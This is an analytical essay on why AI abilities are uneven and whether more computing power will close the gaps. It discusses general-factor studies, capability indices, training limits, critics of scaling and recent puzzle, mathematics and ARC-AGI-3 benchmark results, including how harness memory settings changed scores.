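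Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Suppose someone lists every kind of mental task, gives each a weight, and combines a system's results into one score. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different score. But the choice of weights affects whether the system ranks above people only if it is better than them at some tasks and worse at others. If it were better at every task on the list, any set of positive weights would rank it above people. Their argument is therefore a good reason to distrust announcements that AI has "reached human level", but it would still be clear what it means for AI to be better than people at everything on the list.

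Their prediction is weaker than their argument about weights. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. A different design is a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but little reason to expect a system's weakest abilities to stay below human level, since all its abilities can improve while remaining just as uneven.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. She gives the example of a word problem that asks how many kiwis a boy has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 190, and the size of the kiwis doesn't affect it. Researchers at Apple found that models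 did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this than on the same problems without them. A child who could do the sum might be distracted too, but most people would not expect that of a system that excels at advanced mathematics.

Mitchell concludes that a language model may pass an exam for lawyers without having the other skills that people who pass usually have. The exam gives some indication of how well a person will do the job, partly because the person has not memorised thousands of books.

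### Whether the fault lies in the yardstick

One objection is that AI looks uneven only because people measure it against themselves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point by listing things people cannot do, such as detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Compared with a calculator, people are bizarrely weak at arithmetic. In the notation above, swapping the system and the yardstick turns strengths into weaknesses but leaves the profile just as uneven, so there is no neutral sense in which the machine is the uneven one.

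Some apparent blunders are also more orderly than they seem. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, can give the wrong label after a change too small for a person to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such programs respond consistently to features of the image that people don't notice. The label is still wrong, but the error doesn't mean the program has failed to learn anything.

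A direct way to test the objection is to choose another yardstick. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight kinds of ability in several AI systems and finds that their profiles have broadly the same shape but differ in overall level. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities across the systems. Planning actions and object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight, were among the weakest. The objection is right to the extent that these systems would look fairly even if measured against one another instead of against people.

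Judging AI by a non-human standard does not rescue the scaling argument, because the claim that "AI will surpass human intelligence" is itself a comparison with people. The comparison also matters in practice, because most existing jobs are designed around what people can do. If an employer needs someone to find a part in a cluttered workshop, a machine that can't do this won't help, even if it is excellent by some other standard.

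Some inconsistencies don't depend on human standards. If two wordings of a question have the same answer, a system that gets only one of them right is inconsistent. Likewise, advanced calculations often require comparing decimals, so it is odd for a system that can do them to fail to compare 9.11 with 9.9. Humans are inconsistent in similar ways, as optical illusions show. This kind of evidence reveals brittleness within an ability, but it can't show that a system is worse at planning than at language, because that comparison requires a common unit. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) avoids human comparisons by describing unevenness as the spread in how much training improves different abilities. But comparing a gain in planning with a gain in language also requires a common unit, and the human range is the most convenient one available.

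### A general factor in people and in machines

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or *g*, contributes to all of them. In the simplest version, with all quantities scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, a person's score on test *j* is

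score = λⱼ*g* + (a part specific to that test)

The loading λⱼ is larger for tests that depend more on *g*. The general factor accounts for a share λⱼ² of the variation in scores on test *j*, and the correlation between tests *j* and *k* is λⱼλₖ. If every loading were 0.67, the general factor would account for 45 per cent of the variation, and any two tests would have a correlation of 0.45. The other 55 per cent would not come from *g*, so people could still be good at some things and bad at others.

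Researchers have run the same analysis on language models and found an even stronger factor than in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that it accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in models' scores, and gives 40 to 50 per cent as typical for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly (median 0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79).

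Some analyses find more than one factor. According to *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and machines may need a different set. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a much smaller one at the edge of statistical significance. Models that score high on the smaller one tend to be good at working as agents but bad at vision and mathematics, and the title suggests that these are Claude models.

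These analyses probably exaggerate how unified machine ability is. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* acknowledges that its tests were rather similar to one another, which raises the correlations, and refrains from calling its factor "artificial general intelligence". Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including both old and new models also makes benchmarks look more closely related. Similarly, among children aged four to sixteen, vocabulary would correlate strongly with arithmetic, and both would correlate with shoe size, but this would not show that a single talent lies behind all three, since they all increase with age.

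The general factor is compatible with Mitchell's claim that one skill is a poor guide to others in AI, though the two seem to conflict. The factor describes how models rank against each other, while Mitchell describes what happens when someone applies expectations based on people to a model. A table of invented scores shows how both can be true.

| Test-taker | Recalling facts | Writing programs | Planning a repair |
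|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 40 | 15 |
| Model C | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Model D | 90 | 60 | 25 |
| Typical person | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each model beats the one above it on every test. Across the four models, every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variation. Yet all four models score higher than the typical person at recalling facts and lower at planning a repair. Their scores also become more uneven as the models improve, with the gap between a model's best and worst scores growing from 50 points for Model A to 65 for Model D.

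This can happen because the formula for a correlation subtracts each test's average and divides by its spread. That removes how far each ability is from human level and how fast it is rising, the two things that matter most for the argument from uneven abilities. The correlation also depends on who takes the tests. Adding the typical person to the four models as a fifth test-taker lowers the correlation between recalling facts and planning a repair from 1 to about −0.4.

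### One score from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the common ranking of models on a numerical scale, on which the best score has lately risen by 14 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. No model has taken all of them, and some are much harder than others, so a simple average would not work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the index's method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

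Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. If *s* is the model's expected score as a fraction of full marks, then

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = α(*C* − *D*)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises beyond that point. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without release dates or training compute. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with both. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 does not mean 15 per cent more ability than 130.

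Abilities can improve at different rates even when a single index summarizes them. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming problems, and ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 index points a year, that would take about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

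The index can describe a language model's ability with one number because language models have similar relative strengths and weaknesses. It is less accurate for a test-taker whose pattern is different. A person who isn't a programmer might solve 95 per cent of the ARC-AGI puzzles but score 20 per cent on WeirdML. The formula would give her a capability of 159 from the puzzles and 128 from the programming. No single number between them predicts both scores well, and the gap equals more than two years of progress by the best models.

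*Complementary Intelligence* (2026) calls the idea of a one-dimensional intelligence "actively harmful" for understanding people or machines. That seems too harsh for comparisons between language models, where a single number predicts a good deal, but it is a fair warning against drawing a line for "human level" across a graph of the index.

### Whether maths makes everything else easier

A strong correlation between abilities also does not show whether improving one would improve the others. Companies usually improve many parts of training at once, so scores could rise together even if no ability helped any other. Robin Hanson, the economist who questioned Moravec's choice of examples in 1998, addressed this problem in November 2026.

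He asks the reader to imagine a country that trains its students only in mathematics and gives the best of them the most important jobs. That might go quite well, because people who are good at learning maths tend to be good at learning other hard things. But a country that mainly trained mathematicians and tried to live by selling their advice would stay poor, because the world needs little mathematical consulting and being good at maths doesn't raise productivity enough in other jobs.

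As the example illustrates, the general factor supports using maths to test a model's general ability, but not training on maths to raise it. Someone who picks the model with the best maths score may well get a good all-round model, but a company that trains a model very hard on maths may improve only its maths.

Hanson thinks the answer depends on what makes some people smarter than others. Smarter people might have a few better general skills, which help them learn everything faster, or better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same large set of specific methods more quickly and reliably. He thinks the hardware explanation is more likely. If he is right, an AI system gains broad competence only by learning many separate things, and one that became superhuman at maths and programming would not learn other jobs much faster. He expects that even runaway progress in those two fields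 would take decades to spread through most of the economy.

As evidence, he notes that AI has advanced fastest where people can easily check the answers, and seems to have progressed little in most other jobs. He attributes AI's skill at writing essays to the enormous supply of human text, which fits the idea of a library. The economic part of this evidence is weak because firms take time to change how they work, so the effects of a system that could already do a job might appear in the statistics only years later.

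His view of hardware also supports the scaling argument in one respect. If better brain hardware makes a person better at nearly everything, a larger network might do the same for a machine, provided its training covered nearly everything.

The opposing view is that a few abilities make everything easier to learn. Breaking a problem into parts, noticing one's own mistakes and finding missing information are useful in law and plumbing as well as mathematics. A system that programs well can also write tools for jobs it does badly unaided. GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples is some evidence for this view. So is Amodei's report that skills transfer from checkable tasks to others, though his company has a stake in the answer.

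Both views allow some transfer but disagree about how much. Suppose that learning any one of 100 kinds of work from scratch takes one unit of training. If general skills reduce that training by 90 per cent, learning all 100 takes 10 units, plus the training for the general skills themselves. If they reduce it by only 10 per cent, the total is at least 90 units, and a developer has to train the AI for each job almost from scratch.

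### The enlarged brain and the reply from culture

People who believe in general ability often appeal to human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged six or seven million years ago, and the human brain has since roughly tripled in size while keeping much the same layout. That left little time to evolve separate machinery for mathematics, engineering and law, none of which existed while the brain was growing. They argue that enlarging a general-purpose organ must therefore have made all of these possible at once, and that enlarging a neural network could do the same.

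The growth of the human brain is the best natural example of scaling available, but it is a single example, and human ancestors also acquired language, more skilful hands and a longer childhood. The resulting intelligence is also uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that people pick up language easily and find abstract logic hard.

Those who emphasize culture reply that larger brains did not produce these abilities by themselves. People with brains as large as ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and longer still before anyone wrote. Brain size cannot explain why their descendants built steam engines and they did not. The descendants had a larger stock of methods that earlier generations had worked out and children could learn. On this account, human ability consists largely of Hanson's library, which people built up one method at a time over thousands of years.

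Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn algebra. Humans must also be able to learn from culture, and the capacity to learn almost anything from other people is about as general as an ability can be. But it is an ability to learn, so each skill still has to be acquired from some source.

Language models are unusual because training exposes them to a large part of what people have written almost at once. When a model is still bad at something, those texts may not contain the skill, or the model may have learned it badly. A general improvement in learning could fix the second problem, but it could not teach the model a skill that nobody had written down.

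## Why training leaves some abilities behind

A model acquires only the abilities that its training exercises, so it can miss a skill that nobody has written down. Training can leave out other abilities too, for several reasons. More computing power alone would overcome some of these, but others need new data, new training tasks or a new way of learning.

### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

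In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a model that plays the 15 puzzle to show how scarce examples leave a gap in its abilities. In the puzzle, fifteen numbered tiles sit in a four-by-four frame, and the player slides them into the one empty square until they are in order. Bhatia invented a language of 17 tokens for the game, with one for each tile, one for the empty square and one to mark the puzzle as solved. Each sentence starts with 16 tokens that describe the board, then names the tile that moves at each step and ends with the "solved" token. He generated a million random boards, solved each one with a conventional program, and trained a GPT from scratch to predict the next token in the resulting sentences.

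The model learned to play without being given the rules. On 3,000 boards not in its training data, it gave the same solution as the program 2,996 times, found a different solution twice and failed twice. It could not have memorised the answers, because there are about 10.5 trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output the "solved" token. It gave its initial wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

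The reason is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Every solution does pass through a board one move from the end, so the model had practised the last move a million times, but always after many other moves rather than straight after the opening description.

Using more computing power to train on the same kind of data would do little about this. Even a hundred million random boards would have only about a one in 100,000 chance of including the solved one. A larger network might generalise better, but the training would not penalise it for failing on easy boards. Once somebody noticed the fault, adding easy boards to the data would probably fix it with little effort.

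General language models have read far more widely, but that does not always help. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four of them, including GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a smaller, eight-tile version of the puzzle, without letting them run code or use other tools. Even when a separate program offered them only valid moves, none solved a single puzzle. They had almost certainly read about sliding puzzles, but that had not taught them to keep track of a changing board. With a programming tool, they could have written a program to search for the solution.

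*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a forum post that also describes testing several models on a sliding puzzle, accepts that training on such tasks would remove the failures. The concern is that all their other training had not prepared the models for something so simple. If each gap needs its own repair, developers have to find the gaps one by one, and a system would fail at a new kind of problem until someone retrained it.

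### What companies can check, and what they choose

Reinforcement learning adds a second source of unevenness, because it needs a score for every attempt. Much of the recent progress in reasoning, programming and computer use comes from training on tasks that a program can score, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. People also learn when there is no clear right move and it is hard to tell which action deserved the credit.

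Assigning credit to individual steps is difficult even when a program can mark the result. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, which then applies to all of them. A "value function" would estimate along the way how well the attempt was going, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks a developer could get the same results more slowly without one. Extra computing power could therefore make up for a poor value function, but not for the lack of any way to judge the final result, because there would be no score to train on.

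The model also has to succeed occasionally, or training has no success to reinforce. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, companies deal with this by paying experts, at least hundreds for each skill, to write worked examples and marking schemes. They then have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. More compute allows more attempts, but the experts have to supply the examples.

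Companies must also decide which skills to train. Sutskever told Patel that they hardly had to choose in pretraining, because they used everything. For reinforcement learning, teams at these companies build practice tasks, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the tests on which the company wants its next model to do well. He thinks today's models are like a more extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well, he said, will probably have the better career.

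This would explain why models do better on tests than at work, but it is a conjecture about what happens inside companies. Patel pointed out that it suggests two remedies. A company could build a wider range of practice tasks, which takes people and compute but no new ideas. Or it could look for a method that lets a model get better at other tasks by practising one kind, which money alone can't buy.

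### A theory of uneven training pressure

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* tries to derive unevenness from the mathematics of training. It treats each ability as a number that depends on the model's parameters. Each training step changes every ability by some amount. An ability's share of the training pressure is the size of its own change divided by the sum of the changes in all the abilities. If *G*ᵢ is the total gain in ability *i*, *Ḡ* is the average gain and there are *m* abilities, then unevenness is the variance of the gains:

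*J* = (1/*m*) Σ (*G*ᵢ − *Ḡ*)²

Under the main theorem, if the abilities receive unequal total amounts of pressure during training, *J* must be at least a certain size, apart from an error term. The theorem applies when no training step makes any ability worse and a given amount of pressure always produces a gain between fixed limits.

The proof has a gap. Suppose language gets 90 per cent of the pressure in the first half of training and 20 per cent in the second, while planning gets the rest. Language receives more pressure overall. But if a unit of pressure brings one unit of gain in the first half and four thirds of a unit in the second, both abilities gain 1.17 units and *J* is zero. The theorem holds if each ability's share stays on the same side of the average throughout training.

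A simpler result in the paper bears more directly on computing power. Suppose only one part of the training objective rewards planning, and that part has a hundredth of the weight it could have. Planning will then improve about a hundredth as fast. In principle, a hundred times as many training steps would make up for this, but more steps won't help if nothing in the objective rewards planning.

The theory also doesn't imply that unevenness keeps a system below human level. If the shares stay the same and the total pressure doubles, every gain doubles and *J* quadruples. By this measure, a system could become more uneven while all its abilities passed human level. In the paper's theory, training one ability can also improve another when the two share structure. The paper predicts that larger models with an equally narrow objective will stay uneven, but it reports no experiments.

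### Thinking that leaves no trace in text

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues from psychology that text records what people did but omits much of the thinking behind it. A published proof, for example, seldom mentions its author realising that an earlier approach was hopeless. A model trained to imitate such text may therefore never learn to notice that its own approach has failed. The paper calls such abilities "cognitive dark matter" and includes among them flexibility, lifelong learning, social reasoning, emotional intelligence and the ability to find new explanations for puzzling observations.

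In one test, researchers asked three models from late 2025 to write a web application for practising chess endgames in which White can win in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often they filled it with impossible positions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept doing this after repeated feedback, even though it had already imported a chess library that could have checked the positions. The researchers expect that later models may get this example right.

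They also sorted 37 benchmarks that companies had used for their models into three tiers of ability, and found that almost none tested the highest tier. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classification they borrowed defines that tier as abilities AI research has rarely explored, so one would expect few tests of them.

Their analysis of long tasks is more informative. If every stretch of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length, and Ord had noticed that AI agents' results fitted this pattern. Mineault and colleagues find that success rates fall more slowly than that for models since GPT-4, and more slowly still for people. The table applies their fitted curves to tasks of different lengths. A length of 1 is the length at which that group succeeds half the time.

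| Length of task | Constant risk of failure | Models since GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 84% | 76% | 66% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 17% | 32% |
| 16 | Under 0.01% | 1% | 15% |

The task length at which models succeed half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos, but the curve of success rate against task length barely changed shape. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do relatively well on long tasks because they notice their mistakes and recover. Another possible explanation is that the people tested varied widely in skill. The weaker ones would fail even on short tasks while the experts went on succeeding at long ones, so their combined success rate would fall slowly as tasks got longer, even if nobody recovered from a mistake.

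Mineault and colleagues want to fill the gap by training models on data recorded while people think, such as eye movements, spoken commentary and brain activity. They consider it an open question whether this would work, so they propose collecting about 500 hours of data first. If their diagnosis is right, using more compute to train on ordinary text would be a poor substitute for these recordings.

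### A million times as much text

Even when the training data include a skill, a model may need far more examples of it than a person does. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. The strongest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as much. The comparison is loose because the model also learns far more facts than any person, but the gap remains for single skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience are included, the total is at most a thousandth of the data that developers of self-driving cars have needed.

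A common reply is that people start with billions of years of evolution behind them. According to the essay, however, the human genome takes up at most about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution may have supplied a very good way of learning, but the genome is too small to hold everything a person goes on to learn.

Larger models do learn more from each example, so scaling might close the gap. Hoffmann's formula gives a way to check. It adds one penalty for limited model size, *A*/*N*ᵅ, to another for limited text, *B*/*D*ᵝ. When a developer has divided the compute optimally, the size penalty is β/α times the text penalty. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a text penalty 1 + β/α times as large. It would then need less text by a factor of

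(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann's published values this is about 8.5, and with the corrected ones about 7. So if the formula holds that far beyond the data, increasing size alone could not close a gap of thousands or more.

However, the formula describes only the usual way of training. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen (2024) speculates that very large networks would generalise as people do if developers trained them with unusually large parameter changes and strong penalties against memorising. This would require a new training method as well as a great deal of compute.

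Models learn very inefficiently, but this may not matter commercially. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before writing one would never be worth training, but a company can train a model that way once and use it in billions of conversations. This works for common tasks, where examples exist or experts can write them, but it is expensive for a job that differs in every workplace and does not work for a problem that is new to everyone.

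### Models that stop learning

People usually get much better at a new job over six months, but a finished model's parameters stay the same however long it is used. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, call a model's learning "outsourced" because human experts have to collect new data and rebuild the model. They argue that a bigger training set cannot solve the problem because the world contains endless rare cases and keeps changing, so a system in use will always meet situations that its training did not cover.

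They propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observing, as babies learn to recognise the sounds of their language. It handles large amounts of data well but has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, as a child learns to walk, which can lead to new solutions but takes many attempts. System M directs attention and controls when to switch between observing and acting, a job engineers now do by hand. The researchers describe the design as a high-level roadmap and have not built a system that shows the design can outperform language models.

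Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3, left the company to work on the same problem. He says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that models don't have a very good way to update their knowledge after a failure. The obvious approach is to keep training the model while people use it, but training on new material alone tends to overwrite what a network already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

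With enough compute, a company could avoid the forgetting by adding each day's experience to the original data and training the model again from the beginning. But it would have to pay for a full training run every time, and the model would still learn so slowly from each example that one instructive mistake among trillions of tokens would barely change it.

Some cheaper workarounds do not change the model's parameters. An agent can keep notes on what it has tried and reread them before the next task, and a model with a long context can take in a company's manuals along with the question. GPT-3 showed that a model can learn something from its input alone. Every copy of a model can also share the same notes. Such workarounds may be enough for jobs in which experience consists mainly of facts and procedures. They look less promising for skills that are hard to put into words. The models that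 failed at the eight-tile puzzle did so even with a written description of it.

### Whether something is missing

Some researchers think these problems have a common cause that scaling will not remove. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he regards as more fundamental than the lack of good value functions. In his view, people know much less than a model but know it more deeply, and a fifteen-year-old would not make some of the model's mistakes. He expects a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces another part of the interview, in which he said that people make up for what they don't know by continual learning, so even a superintelligent fifteen-year-old would know very little at first.

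Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023) disputes the idea that a model which predicted text as well as people do would have human abilities. Skalse cites evidence that even GPT-1 beat people at guessing the next word, yet it was far below human level at answering questions. Human-level prediction is therefore not enough, and defenders of scaling have to claim that some higher level would be. One commenter replied that people care about getting the content right, not the exact wording, so the test may not measure the kind of prediction that matters.

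Another objection uses the example of a lookup table that stores every passage it has seen and what came next. With enough text and memory, the table would predict as well as anything could, but no real table could be big enough. Steady improvement with scale is therefore not enough unless somebody can supply the data and compute to reach the required level of performance.

Skalse also distinguishes memorising from understanding, and gives the example of a simple network that learns to copy a binary number from its input to its output. If all the training numbers are odd, and so end in 1, the network can learn to always output 1 as the last digit, and then it gets even numbers wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has used examples like this since the 1990s to argue that neural networks need some way to apply a rule to any value, as a line of algebra does. He expects human-level AI to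 combine deep learning with explicit symbols and rules.

A small experiment supports combining neural networks with non-neural programs. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a small fraction of a cent each. In a contest using other puzzles from the same benchmark, they combined it with the previous year's best neural system and scored 31.5 per cent. They report that the combination did better than either part alone. But two different solvers often do better together than apart, so this does not show that neural networks lack something essential.

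Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks language models lack the brain's way of learning. In his essay series *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that people created language, science and industry without anyone to copy, while language models get most of their ability from imitating people. GPT-6 Astra's proofs of open Erdős conjectures count against the strongest version of this view, because the model had no human proof to imitate. But a computer could check those proofs, so they don't show that a model could start a new field whose results nobody yet knows how to judge.

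Several of these arguments, if correct, would also rule out human intelligence. A commenter on Skalse's post observed that people forget things too, and that the brain is a neural network, yet people can reason with rules. Skalse replied that the brain does not start blank and does not seem to learn the way artificial networks do. He did not think any of his arguments strongly refuted scaling, and he wrote them when GPT-3 was the main example.

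### How long a new idea would take

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that human-level AI could arrive soon even if the sceptics are right that it needs a new method. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *a* years a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. The Transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years.

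The same formula gives a 25 per cent chance that the next advance on the scale of the Transformer will take more than 27 years. The formula estimates the time until some important advance, which may not be the one that AI needs, and AI may need more than one. Alexander's other argument is more persuasive. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up, and now they have the hardware. If somebody found a better method, a company could quickly try it with as much compute as it liked.

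This reply defends early forecasts, not the claim that computing power is enough. Alexander adds that companies won't risk switching while language models still improve with scale, and that they will try existing alternatives if that improvement stops. Some people are already pursuing alternatives. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, has raised more than $1 billion to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of imitating human data, and LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised a similar amount.

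In a survey the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of them were academics, and they answered before the models of the past year and a half appeared. Leaders of AI companies tend to be more hopeful, but not all are sure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recently said there was a roughly 50 per cent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas, Transformer reports.

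## What became of the weak spots as systems grew

If AI systems lack something that more computing power cannot supply, some of their weaknesses should persist as the systems grow. Several weaknesses that sceptics used to cite have almost disappeared from the tests designed to expose them, while others have barely changed or have become subtler. The improvements don't prove that computing power was the cause, because companies usually change the data, the practice tasks and the surrounding software between models as well as the size of the training run.

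### Puzzles and research mathematics

The ARC-AGI tests aim to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When the ARC Prize Foundation released these puzzles in March 2025, the best models solved only a few per cent. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8 per cent at 50 cents a puzzle, according to foundation results included in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model.

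Both computing power and targeted training could explain this. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside Astra, scored 85.8 per cent at 13 cents a puzzle, so spending more seems to help, though the two models may also differ in their training. The foundation doesn't publish the puzzles it uses for official scores, but a company can use a program to create and mark any number of similar ones for training.

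FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections make the scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't account for most of the rise. Even if errors had made two fifths of the old problems unsolvable, a model that solved all the others would have scored about 60 per cent.

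Mathematics is the most favourable case for scaling, because a company can check answers and so turn computing power directly into practice. The weak spot has also moved to harder problems. A pre-release version of the same model solved only 2 of the 68 open Erdős conjectures in its benchmark run.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

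The scores differ mainly because the model could remember more of its reasoning with one harness than with the other. A harness is a program that sends the model the state of the game, receives its move, and sends the new state in another request. With the foundation's Standard harness, the model can carry forward any notes it chooses to keep but loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. With the Provider Adapter harness, the earlier reasoning stays available, and the software condenses it when the conversation gets long.

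The two published scores also come from runs with different settings for how much the model reasons before each move. The table shows each score with the cost of its run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

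At the same "high" setting, the scores were 54.8 and 99.9 per cent. The runs with the better memory also cost less, so a bigger budget cannot explain their higher scores. With the Standard harness, more reasoning per move raised the score and lowered the cost, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference.

Both the model and the harness contributed to Astra's score, though *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness and 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent when the official harness discarded its reasoning after each move. It scored 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own run, which kept the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.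 Even with its reasoning kept, Sol scored well below Astra's result with the Standard harness.

Which score is fairer depends on what you want to know. The Standard harness tests every company's model the same way, while the Provider Adapter shows the performance a customer could get. The Provider Adapter is also closer to the human test, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built specifically for the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and the cost are reported with the results.

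Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement from Sol to Astra came from computing power, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Practice on similar games may also have helped, since anyone can play sample games on the foundation's website. Astra's play does count against Marcus's view that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Astra is a language model, yet on its own it wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the board.

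### Screens, objects and paid work

AI's progress in using computers is harder to judge. In tests by Browser Use, which makes software for web-browsing agents, GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded 82 per cent of the time and its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, 81 per cent. The newer model was faster and 35 per cent cheaper, so the improvement was mainly in efficiency. Mowshowitz's review gives no human score. The remaining failures could come from the model or from the tools that show it the page and carry out its clicks.

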